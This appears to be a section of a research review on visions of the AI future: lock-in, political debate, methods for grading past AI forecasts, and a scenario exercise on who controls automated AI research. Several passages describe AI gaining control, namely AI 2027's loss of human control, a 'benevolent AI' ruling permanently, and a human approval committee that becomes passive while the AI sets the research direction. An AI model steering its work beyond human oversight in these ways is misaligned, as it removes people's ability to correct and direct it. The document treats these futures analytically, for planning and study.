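Some people who hear that an AI future is inevitable do seem to lose hope. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) draws on workshops with German pupils aged 15 to 18, who often felt that they had little influence over a future dominated by AI. The researchers call this "AI resignation" and attribute it partly to stories of inevitability. But they had no comparison group, and several of the pupils' complaints were about how hard it was to put down their phones, which can make pupils feel helpless even if they have never heard that AGI is inevitable.

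The strongest evidence for lock-in is financial. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised that amount in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. The total covers data centres, equipment and energy, along with some unrelated items. The build-out has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash is going out than coming in. Companies in that position need AI to earn money and have good reason to oppose any law that would slow it down.

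These commitments tie the companies to computing on a vast scale, but not necessarily to superintelligence, since the same buildings could run ordinary chatbots or drug research. To measure the lock-in, a researcher would need to know how many of the leases the companies could cancel or sublet, and at what price. A vision isn't the only possible cause of the spending, because more than a billion people already use AI and serving them takes computers.

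### What people still argue about

Politicians still propose alternatives to superintelligence, so the vision of its inevitability has not foreclosed them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine attacked it in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), and reported that Casar now wanted the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The bill has not become law and may never do so, but people are debating the option in public instead of dropping it without argument.

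The idea of slowing down has also reached the industry. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Dario Amodei called in September for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI. Three years earlier, Blumenthal had thought a pause would not happen. Amodei's proposal is milder than a pause, and a call for cooperation requires little of a company until others accept it.

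A European ban on apps that create fake nude images of people began to apply in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). This shows that a government can still forbid a use of AI after the technology has spread. But the case is only partly encouraging for supporters of regulation, because the amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

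Writers offer rival visions as well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They describe a technology with large effects, but without the independent, superintelligent machines found in both the hopeful and the frightening visions. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) classifies the ways people already resist the idea that AI is inevitable.

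Fast Company Middle East gives an encouraging precedent. For about 15 years, smartphones seemed an unavoidable part of teenage life, and then American school districts began to ban them. This was fairly easy to reverse because schools can collect phones at the door and return them in the afternoon, and no long-term contract committed them to allowing phones in classrooms.

Much of the argument about AI's inevitability in 2025 and 2026 depends on whether "inevitable" means that nobody could stop AI or that it will continue. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that STS has conclusively rejected technological determinism, the idea that technology alone shapes society. Finn similarly writes that AI's seeming inevitability comes from human choices. Both are reasons to doubt that nobody could stop AI, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it will continue, because choices can be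 highly predictable. No law of nature makes people drive out of a city on the Friday before a holiday, yet the traffic jam is almost certain. Somebody who expects AGI because thousands of well-paid people are trying to build it doesn't have to be a determinist, and somebody who wants to stop it has to change what those people do.

On this evidence, foreclosure is a poor description of public debate about AI in late 2026, because people openly propose bans, pauses and rival visions. It may still describe some institutions, such as a ministry or company where nobody would think to suggest doing without AI. Lock-in is more plausible, at least for the companies with the largest commitments, though nobody has shown how much of it a shared vision caused.

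### Visions that add options

Losing some options can be worth it. In the tutor country, engineers, teachers and parliament won't put in the time to get AI tutors working unless they all expect roughly the same thing, and a shared vision gives them that expectation. A ministry that kept every possibility open would end up with a few unfinished trials and no better schools. So a critic who shows that a vision has narrowed the options still has to show that the lost ones were worth keeping, or that the people affected had no say.

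Beck and colleagues argue that imaginaries may open up political choices as well as close them down, and warnings about AI illustrate this. Duties that apply only to the most powerful models, and a state institute that tests for extreme risks, are new tools of government. O'Sullivan cites them as signs that imagined dangers have captured regulation, but they are equally good evidence that imagined dangers gave governments new ways to act. Whether the new tools came at the expense of labour protections, as he suggests, depends on whether those protections would otherwise have passed.

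Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work in campaigning, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, the extinction story is less dominant than its critics fear.

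It has still changed what politicians propose. In 2018 the legal scholar Julia Powles complained that people always wanted to fix AI systems and "never to use a different system or no system at all", a passage that Bareis and Katzenbach quote with approval. Eight years later, two members of Congress proposed having no system at all for superintelligence, a technology that O'Sullivan calls theoretical.

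## Checking imagined futures against what happened

A vision of the future can shape budgets and laws for years and still turn out to be wrong. Researchers who study imaginaries disagree about whether they should care when this happens.

### Whether to check at all

Course material from S4D4C, a European project on science diplomacy, argues that all visions of the future are fiction and that studying their accuracy in hindsight is "analytically redundant". On this view, researchers should study the effects of voicing a vision, such as helping people win grants or shifting a policy debate.

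There is a good case for explaining why people held a vision of the future without referring to whether it came true. President Park added science to the South Korean constitution in 1972 because of what he wanted and expected at the time. How the country's reactors performed in the 1990s can't explain his decision, because he couldn't have known it. Historians who rely on hindsight may also treat every failed vision as foolish, even if the people who held it had good reasons.

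Beckert (2016), in *Imagined Futures*, makes a related argument about capitalism. Nobody can know whether a new product will sell, but a shared picture of the future keeps doubt from paralysing investors, so they can commit money and coordinate their decisions even if the picture proves inaccurate. Suckert (2022), in *Back to the Future*, reviews sociological research on how people imagine the future, and leaves out sociologists' own attempts to predict it. That scope is reasonable and doesn't imply that accuracy is unimportant.

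But Beckert's "even if" depends on someone having checked what happened. He distinguishes his theory from the idea that predictions tend to fulfil themselves, and only a record of outcomes can show which of the two fits current investment in AI.

Judging whether people mistook an imagined future for an actual one also requires a record of how past visions turned out. Nordmann could criticise a writer for dropping the "if" from a claim about the future before knowing what happened, because the reasoning was bad either way. But to say that the writer was also too confident, he would need to know how often futures of that kind arrive. Without that record, it is hard to check a critic who calls a vision a fantasy or a promoter who calls it a plan.

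Researchers who set accuracy aside also tend to return to it later. In *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, Ballatore and Natale (2023) write that truth and falsity don't define a technological myth, and that they are agnostic about whether machines could match human intelligence in general. They argue that the dispute between believers and sceptics keeps the myth alive, a claim that doesn't depend on which side is right. But they conclude that hopes of such machines "are still likely to be disappointed". This prediction has no date or numerical probability, so it can't be checked against what happens.

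Researchers can study the effects of imagined futures together with their accuracy. In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) compared past images of how information technology would change traffic and transport with what followed, and identified seven features that such images often neglect. They also argued that promises naturally start out sweeping, because this helps get a technology started, and later become more modest. But few studies of imaginaries are historical, so forecasters and bloggers have done most of the checking of AI visions.

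### From a speech to a list of claims

Suppose the education minister in the tutor country says, "By 2030 every school will have an AI tutor, poor pupils will catch up with rich ones, and we will be a fairer nation." To check this, a researcher has to separate the claims from the wishes, decide what would fulfil each claim, and then score the claims.

Extracting predictions from a story is hard. In August 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each year of AI from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) turned three years of this story into 35 claims. For example, the sentence "The hype is building" became a claim that hype was building in 2022. The grader also used a language model, o3-mini, to extract claims. It found two predictions the grader had missed, but it merged others and graded one about 2030, which could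 not yet be checked. Merging is a problem because a single sentence can contain several predictions. Kokotajlo's sentence about the largest models of 2023 covers their size, cost and training time, and he could be right about one and wrong about another.

The minister's "fairer nation" is a wish unless she names a measure of fairness. Her other two claims are partly promises, so if they fail, the researcher should record whether the ministry tried to keep them. Kokotajlo's scenario described one plausible course of events, and he wasn't confident of every detail, so grading each sentence as a forecast holds it to a stricter standard than he intended. Warnings are the hardest to judge, since people may have prevented the disaster by listening.

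The researcher should then write down what would count as fulfilment before looking at the results. A school might "have" a tutor because it bought one licence, or because every pupil uses it weekly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would change each of its verdicts. This is good practice because readers can later check whether the grader changed the criteria. As of mid-2026, it rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open, and the other two as too early to grade.

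The simplest way to score predictions is to count how many came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. It has graded 69 so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half. The publisher grades its own predictions, but it publishes the results, including the misses.

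A hit rate doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicts every year that companies will release new chatbots will be right every time. The grader of Kokotajlo's story therefore also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to suggest it). This helps, but he assigned the ratings in 2025, when it was hard to remember what had seemed obvious in 2021.

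### The Brier score

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by giving probabilities, which state their confidence in advance. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.02 to an event that then happens, and another gives 0.98 to an event that doesn't. Their scores are

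(0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 and (0.98 − 0)² = 0.9604.

The first forecaster dismissed a future that happened, and the second was nearly certain of one that didn't. The Brier score penalises both errors equally. It doesn't measure their consequences, which may be very unequal, because ignoring a real danger can be far worse than preparing for one that never comes.

A single bad score also proves little. If somebody gives 2 percent to each of 50 events and exactly one happens, the average score is

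(0.9604 + 49 × 0.0004) / 50 = 0.0196,

which is excellent, and the 2 percent was exactly right. So a researcher needs many forecasts from the same person before calling them overconfident.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a simple format that others could copy. For each of five kinds of task, including mathematics and video games, it names one task that AI has about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should fail at about one of the five easier tasks, and the average Brier score should be around 0.16. If AI manages all five, the forecaster will look impressive but may have been too cautious.

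### Futures that arrived late

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, which would reason by logical rules and run on many processors at once. The ministry also wanted machines that could hold a conversation, translate languages and interpret pictures. It spent about $400 million. By 1992 the researchers had built working parallel computers, but they hadn't reached the most ambitious goals, and Japanese computer companies had little use for the results. Ballatore and Natale count the project among AI's failures, along with the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme that was partly a response to it.

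That response supports the people who think effects matter more than accuracy, since a mistaken vision in Tokyo influenced public spending in Washington. But the case also shows why scoring a prediction has to include its date. The claim about conversation was wrong by its 1992 deadline but came true about 30 years later, when companies trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text instead of writing logical rules. Anyone who concluded in 1992 that talking computers were a fantasy made the opposite mistake.

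Elon Musk's 2019 promise about self-driving cars was easier to check. That April, he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, though he expected regulators to approve them only in some places. Tesla had none by the end of 2020. It opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat supervising each ride.

In October 2020, though, Tesla's rival Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. A prediction that some company would offer driverless rides to the public in 2020 would have been right. Musk was wrong about the company and the scale, and people who took his failure as proof that driverless taxis were impossible were also wrong.

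People who write about AI online also make short-term predictions that turn out wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that by the end of 2025 some model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The best score it lists is 37.2 percent.

### Futures that arrived early

The best evidence of the opposite error comes from a tournament in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or disease, and others "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI then achieved:

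| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached gold level at the olympiad in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both far worse than the score for a forecast of 50%.

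The other three rows need more care because their thresholds are the scores that models later reached, which nobody could have picked in 2022. Even ideal forecasters would give such results an average probability of only about 50 percent, since the actual score should exceed their median estimate half the time. But the averages over all four rows were 9.7 percent for superforecasters and 24.6 percent for experts, so both groups clearly underestimated progress.

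The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 32 or 60 times as much as the machines actually did. So they weren't pessimistic about all technology, and assuming that "everything comes sooner than forecasters think" would have made their climate forecasts worse.

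Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. A researcher checking a vision should therefore compare it with a trend line as well as with what happened. An essay that was right about AI doesn't show much foresight if extending the trend would have given the same answer.

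In 2026 AI moved on from Olympiad problems, which have known answers and are meant for teenagers, to problems that nobody had solved. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) regards at least three of them as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and says that AI, or people with a lot of help from it, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people had been mocking AI models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently.

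The October release also shows why forecasts need to define success. About 63 percent of the 372 problems have full solutions, and another 27 percent have solutions to special cases. A forecast that a single release would solve 300 open problems would be right if special cases count (about 335) and wrong if they don't (about 234). The number of problems attempted matters too. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly 9 percent of them, compared with 45 percent in an earlier announcement. A forecast that AI would produce hundreds of new results would therefore have been right, but not a forecast that it would solve most of the problems it tried.

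Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, Quasi-Riemann, was "complete science fiction". This suggests that at least one specialist had dismissed a possibility that came true. But Santens was recalling his opinion afterwards, without a date or a probability, and surprised people may remember being more certain than they were. The tournament is better evidence because its forecasters recorded their numbers three years before the olympiad result.

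### Grading two scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is unusual in covering technology, business and politics year by year, and he published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The outside grader judged the first three years as follows:

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

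(The grader's own total row contains an adding error, so these totals are the sums of the yearly figures.)

More than half the claims were right, but the share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. This decline is expected, because each year of the story builds on guesses about the year before. The grader was most impressed by claims about the computing power of the largest training run and about revenue covering the cost of training. He spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general picture.

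Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the later years of Kokotajlo's forecast with him. Kokotajlo had expected AI agents that could use a computer and browse the internet to appear in 2025, and they did. But he thought companies would get there by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, and they instead used mathematics, coding and web research. Grading only the outcome would miss this error, which affects how far to trust the next forecast, since someone who was right for the wrong reason may have been lucky. Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky with the exact years.

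Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the story as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge. Selection is a more serious problem, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and people went back to grade this story partly because it looked so good. Testing whether detailed stories are reliable in general would require collecting all the ones from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

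Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published that next scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027, and humans may lose control. In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, giving each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65.

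Dividing the time the scenario allowed for an event by this pace gives the time it would take if the pace held. An event due in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would instead arrive after 24 / 0.65 ≈ 37 months, in May 2028. The writers calculate that at this pace the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if they allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

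The 0.65 figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The writers first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, then across them. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84, largely because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Their reason for using categories is sensible, but they should have chosen the method before they knew the results.

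They also had to decide which version of their forecast to check. One measure is how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. Progress on it was 1.04 times the pace in their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained a mistake. The graph seems the fairer standard because it is what readers saw.

Another prediction concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. After publication, a trial by the evaluator METR found that early-2025 AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so the writers lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. They now think AI in late 2025 helped about as much as they had originally believed it did at the start of the story. In the discussion below the post, AI Futures Project adds that the grade is arguably too harsh, because there was progress during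 the year, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed.

Grading your own predictions is risky, but the writers published a spreadsheet of every measurable prediction and admitted that some were easy. One passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. The larger weakness is that a single pace only makes sense if reality is following the scenario's path at a different speed. If some things run ahead while others fall behind, the average may describe neither the scenario nor the real world.

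### Capability and social effect

How closely events kept pace with *AI 2027* varied by subject. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading companies' did in the scenario.

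Other forecasters made the same two mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of predictions for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, predicting 88 percent by December when the actual score was 81 percent, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

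These results contradict the common idea that forecasters get the technology right but expect society to change too fast. Although the grader of Kokotajlo's story had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its social ones, and that it was too pessimistic about what AI could do, Kokotajlo also underestimated how many people would use AI. He predicted that hundreds of millions would talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, and the number is already over a billion.

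His worst predictions were about politics. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided between groups with separate technology, and neither happened on the scale he described. He assumed technology companies would keep favouring the left in content moderation and the right would build its own alternatives. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others supported Donald Trump. Knowing exactly what the models would be able to do might not have prevented this mistake.

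Social effects are also harder to measure. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI propaganda might be negligible or as widespread as he had feared, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. A score sheet should list such a claim as "unknown", since "partly right" would give the forecaster credit for something nobody has measured.

Collier suggested that people with bold expectations about AI underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo had expected new chip factories to ease the shortage in 2024, but most of them were late. Hydrogen and carbon capture also fit this explanation. Kokotajlo calls the explanation a myth and points to how fast people took up AI, but chatbots spread through phones and computers that people already owned. Tesla's robotaxis are a better counterexample, because the company had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road in 2019 and the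 missing part was mostly software.

In mathematics, the gap between what AI can do and its practical effects is currently very wide. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. One result is a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but he doesn't expect anyone to use the new version soon. He does expect some of the ideas to have practical value once people understand them. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that AI would soon solve famous open problems and then change engineering within weeks would have been right about the first claim and wrong about the second, and a single score for both would hide this.

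The practitioners interviewed in Finland and Singapore in 2018 and 2019 can't be scored in this way, because most of what they said had no date. Researchers who plan similar interviews could ask each person for two or three predictions, each with a date and a probability, covering both what AI will be able to do and who will use it. These questions would add a few minutes to each interview and leave a record that someone could check in ten years.

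Even a good forecasting record may not predict accuracy on larger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the first 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. So neither people who expect disaster nor people who don't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, so his judgment decides the answer. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters' Brier score will be about 0.98 and the experts' about 0.83. If he doesn't, both will be below 0.01.

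## Using imaginaries to consider more futures

Forecasters can only answer questions that somebody has thought to ask. They might estimate when AI will do most AI research, for example, but a government that knew the date still wouldn't know who will decide what the AI works on. People who study imaginaries are well placed to find questions like this because they already collect rival visions and look for what each one leaves out.

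A group can turn that work into an exercise in anticipation by mapping the current visions, listing the assumptions they share, varying those assumptions, and bringing in people whose visions are missing. It then builds several futures, gives probabilities where it has evidence, and names early signs of each future. The example here is who controls AI research once AI does most of it.

### Mapping the visions and their assumptions

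Many of the visions already discussed imply an answer, and newer texts add others. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies and expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing autocracy after AGI and making any new global governance explicitly temporary.

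| Vision | Who would control the research |
|---|---|
| A race between nations | Companies, with their government's support |
| Andreessen's free markets | Whichever entrepreneurs do it best |
| MIRI's global "off switch" | Governments acting together |
| DAIR's community research | The people whom the research affects |
| The benevolent AI that Teslo heard about | The AI |
| The society of agents described by Bratton and colleagues | Many people and agents, with nobody in overall charge |
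| Temporary global governance, from Forethought | An international body, for a limited time |

Some of these answers are extrapolations, since Andreessen and DAIR weren't writing about automated research. The map should also record who holds each vision. The American government and much of American industry support the race, while some of the other visions appear in only one essay.

The next step is to list what the visions take for granted, for example by completing the sentence "this could only happen if..." for each vision and seeing which answers recur. The STEPS Centre suggests asking who and what an imaginary includes or leaves out, and where people draw the boundaries.

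The question assumes that AI will do most AI research. Most of the visions also treat control as a single thing, although one person could choose the experiments, another could stop them and a third could decide who may use the results. Other assumptions appear in only some of the visions. The man Teslo met thought nobody could stop superintelligence, and O'Sullivan finds the same belief among technology leaders, but MIRI's proposal depends on governments being able to stop it. The man Teslo met also expected AI rule to be permanent, whereas Forethought wants arrangements that people can undo.

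A shared assumption may still be true, so the group should write down the evidence for each one before changing it. Otherwise it will treat being unconventional as a reason for believing something.

### Varying the assumptions and finding the missing people

The group can't vary every assumption. Three assumptions with two possible answers each give 8 combinations, but ten give 1,024. It makes sense to choose those where a different answer would change what somebody should do now. For this question, they might be whether one developer is far ahead or many are level, whether outsiders can stop the research, and whether people can later reverse the arrangement.

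The more interesting of the eight combinations include those in which one company is far ahead and outsiders can stop its research. These resemble a regulated monopoly, such as a water company. None of the seven visions describes this arrangement, although it is a familiar way to run an important service.

The group then needs people whose visions are not on the map. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 25 scholars described stories about AI that they thought people rarely told. Their suggestions included gardening and cooking, friendship, care for elderly people, endangered species and meditation. The list is useful, but the group also needs to ask people such as care workers, who might want a different story about care than scholars do.

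For the question about AI research, the missing people include university scientists who can't afford enough computers, people in countries without a leading AI company, and workers who would have to use whatever the research produces. They may want to change the question. A nurse might care less about who controls the research than about whether her hospital can refuse the next system. The group would then see that it had assumed everyone has to accept the results, and it should go back and vary that assumption. If the organisers invite the nurse only after settling the assumptions, she can do little more than comment on futures that other people have imagined.

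### Building the futures

With these assumptions the group could write five short accounts of 2035:

- One company is far ahead. Its executives set the AI's research goals, and everyone else learns the results when the company releases a product.
- Governments license the research. International inspectors can halt an experiment, but their powers expire every five years unless the member states renew them.
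- Thousands of firms, hospitals and universities run teams of AI agents that build on each other's results. Each organisation can stop its own agents, but nobody can stop them all.
- A human committee approves every experiment. It no longer understands the proposals, has not rejected one for years, and leaves the AI to set the direction in practice.
- AI still doesn't do most of the research, because a law forbids it or because people remain better at choosing experiments.

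The fifth future is there because the original question contains an "if", and Nordmann's work shows how easily people forget an "if". The fourth ends much like the future with the benevolent AI in Teslo's essay, except that nobody decides to hand over power. A group that imagined only a dramatic takeover would probably miss the fourth future.

### Probabilities and early signs

There is some evidence about when AI might do most AI research, including the graded record of the *AI 2027* scenario. There is much less evidence about who would control it. The group should give a probability for the first question and be more careful with the second.

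Treating all the futures as equally likely makes their probabilities depend on how many the group happened to write. Suppose forecasters give a 70 percent chance that AI will do most AI research by 2035. The first four futures then share that 70 percent, so each gets 17.5. If someone splits the first future, control by one company, into one version with an American company and one with a Chinese company, five futures share the 70 percent and each gets 14. The probability of control by one company has risen from 17.5 to 28 percent without any new evidence.

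Leaving out the numbers doesn't solve this, because readers who see five futures side by side may still assume they are equally likely. The group can at least give reasons for ranking them. Companies already run most of the leading research, so the first future requires fewer changes than the second, which would need many governments to agree. The futures also overlap. The inspectors in the second could become as passive as the committee in the fourth, so anyone adding up probabilities needs a rule for which future to count that case under.

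The last step is to look for early signs. A sign is useful if it is much more likely on the way to one future than on the way to another:

| Future | Possible early sign |
|---|---|
| One company | The leading company stops selling access to its best research model |
| Licences | A law lets inspectors halt a large training run |
| Many teams of agents | Cheap models that anyone can download do research nearly as well as the best ones |
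| Passive committee | The share of rejected experiments falls towards zero as the proposals get harder to follow |
| People still do most of it | AI companies hire more researchers even as their AI tools improve |

Suppose the group thinks the one-company future is three times as likely as the licensing one. It also thinks that a law on halting training runs has a 60 percent chance of passing by the end of 2028 if the world is heading for licensing, and a 10 percent chance if it is heading for control by one company. If the law passes, the odds of licensing against one company become

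(1 × 0.6) : (3 × 0.1) = 2 : 1.

If it doesn't pass, they become

(1 × 0.4) : (3 × 0.9) = 1 : 6.75.

Both results are informative, but the release of a better AI model would hardly change the odds of these futures, because one is likely in nearly all of them.

Statements by company leaders are usually weak evidence because they are so easy to make. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models "worth considering". Legg could have said this in any of the five futures. A company delaying a profitable model for six months would be much better evidence.

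A government would learn from a single forecast of 70 percent by 2035 that it should prepare and roughly how long it has. It would also learn what to prepare from the five futures. A law that requires human approval for every experiment looks sufficient until somebody describes the passive committee. The government might then require companies to publish how many experiments their committees reject, which is cheap and would be useful in at least three of the futures. It would also see that an expiry date on inspectors' powers helps if they abuse their position, but that the powers could run out during a dangerous experiment.

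The forecast's one advantage is that someone can score it in 2035. The group can get some of this benefit by turning each early sign into a forecast.

### Four methods

Researchers have developed several methods that cover parts of this process.

*Vision assessment* covers the mapping and the assumptions. A researcher asks who produced a promise about a technology, what assumptions it rests on and whether it should influence a decision as much as it does. One person can do this from documents in a few weeks. It suits a government that already has a confident strategy nobody has examined, but it doesn't add new futures to consider.

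*Anticipatory governance* tries to bring this kind of questioning into research as it happens. Urueña describes how it developed. From the mid-1960s, technology assessment meant experts giving policymakers supposedly objective, value-free advice about a technology's likely effects. Critics soon wanted to include citizens and their values. The Collingridge dilemma, formulated in 1980, is that people can influence a technology most easily early on, when they know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, it may be too entrenched to change.

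In the mid-1980s, assessors in the Netherlands responded by moving their work into the design of technology. In the early 2000s, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed making assessment part of the research, with social scientists and engineers working together from the start. Anticipatory governance developed around 2008, and a centre at Arizona State University tried it on nanotechnology with American government funding.

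For the question about AI research, a social scientist would sit with a company's engineers as they automated their work, asking at each stage who could still refuse an experiment. This could influence decisions that outsiders hear about only a year later. However, the company has to let the social scientist in and can ignore what she says. Timing is also difficult with AI, because Urueña cites the advice to intervene early enough to be constructive but late enough to be meaningful, and that period may last only a few months.

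*From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes *participatory workshops* as a way to make planning for the future more democratic, especially for people who are often absent from policy discussions. It also suggests that AI could help by simulating collective preferences. Simulation would be cheaper than holding a workshop, but a model trained on existing text may well repeat the visions that text already contains. It is most likely to leave out people who would change the question being discussed, such as a nurse.

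*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 works that used scenarios to explore the future of computing, and 20 of them created the scenarios in workshops. In some workshops, young Black adults or other groups designed the futures they wanted. One of the works describes this as a way for communities to form their own sociotechnical imaginaries that they can act on, against the large ones that institutions and markets shape.

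*Backcasting* starts from a future that people want and works back to the present. Suppose the group wants people outside the AI companies to be able to stop a dangerous experiment in 2040. That would require an inspectorate by 2035, with staff who understood the experiments, and a law by 2030 to create it. Universities would need to start training inspectors before 2030, so the first step would be to set up a training course, which people can easily overlook when they are discussing superintelligence.

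*Entangled AI* (Köves, Feher and colleagues, 2024) describes in full a backcasting exercise on AI. In summer 2022, 16 people in Hungary, including AI developers, academics, a lawyer and a journalist, took part in two one-day workshops. On the first day, participants moved between small groups and wrote short headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into one vision, which the participants reviewed. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out which steps would be needed by 2050, 2040 and 2025. The researchers then mapped how the goals and steps affected each other.

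The participants imagined AI as closely connected with people, society and nature. They wrote that "AI does not exist independently, but in close interaction with humanity", and that it would reflect people's ethical choices. Köves and colleagues later called this "entangled AI".

This vision of a good future is more developed than those of most of the Budapest students. But it is hard to object to, which makes it less useful for a decision. If AI reflects people's choices, somebody has to decide whose choices count when a company and its users want different things. Backcasting works best when people agree on a goal and need to work out how to reach it. If they disagree about the goal, a workshop that develops several futures is a better start, because backcasting from one vision would hide the disagreement. Backcasting also doesn't test whether the steps are likely to work, so a forecaster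 should assess them afterwards.

### Recent exercises and their effects

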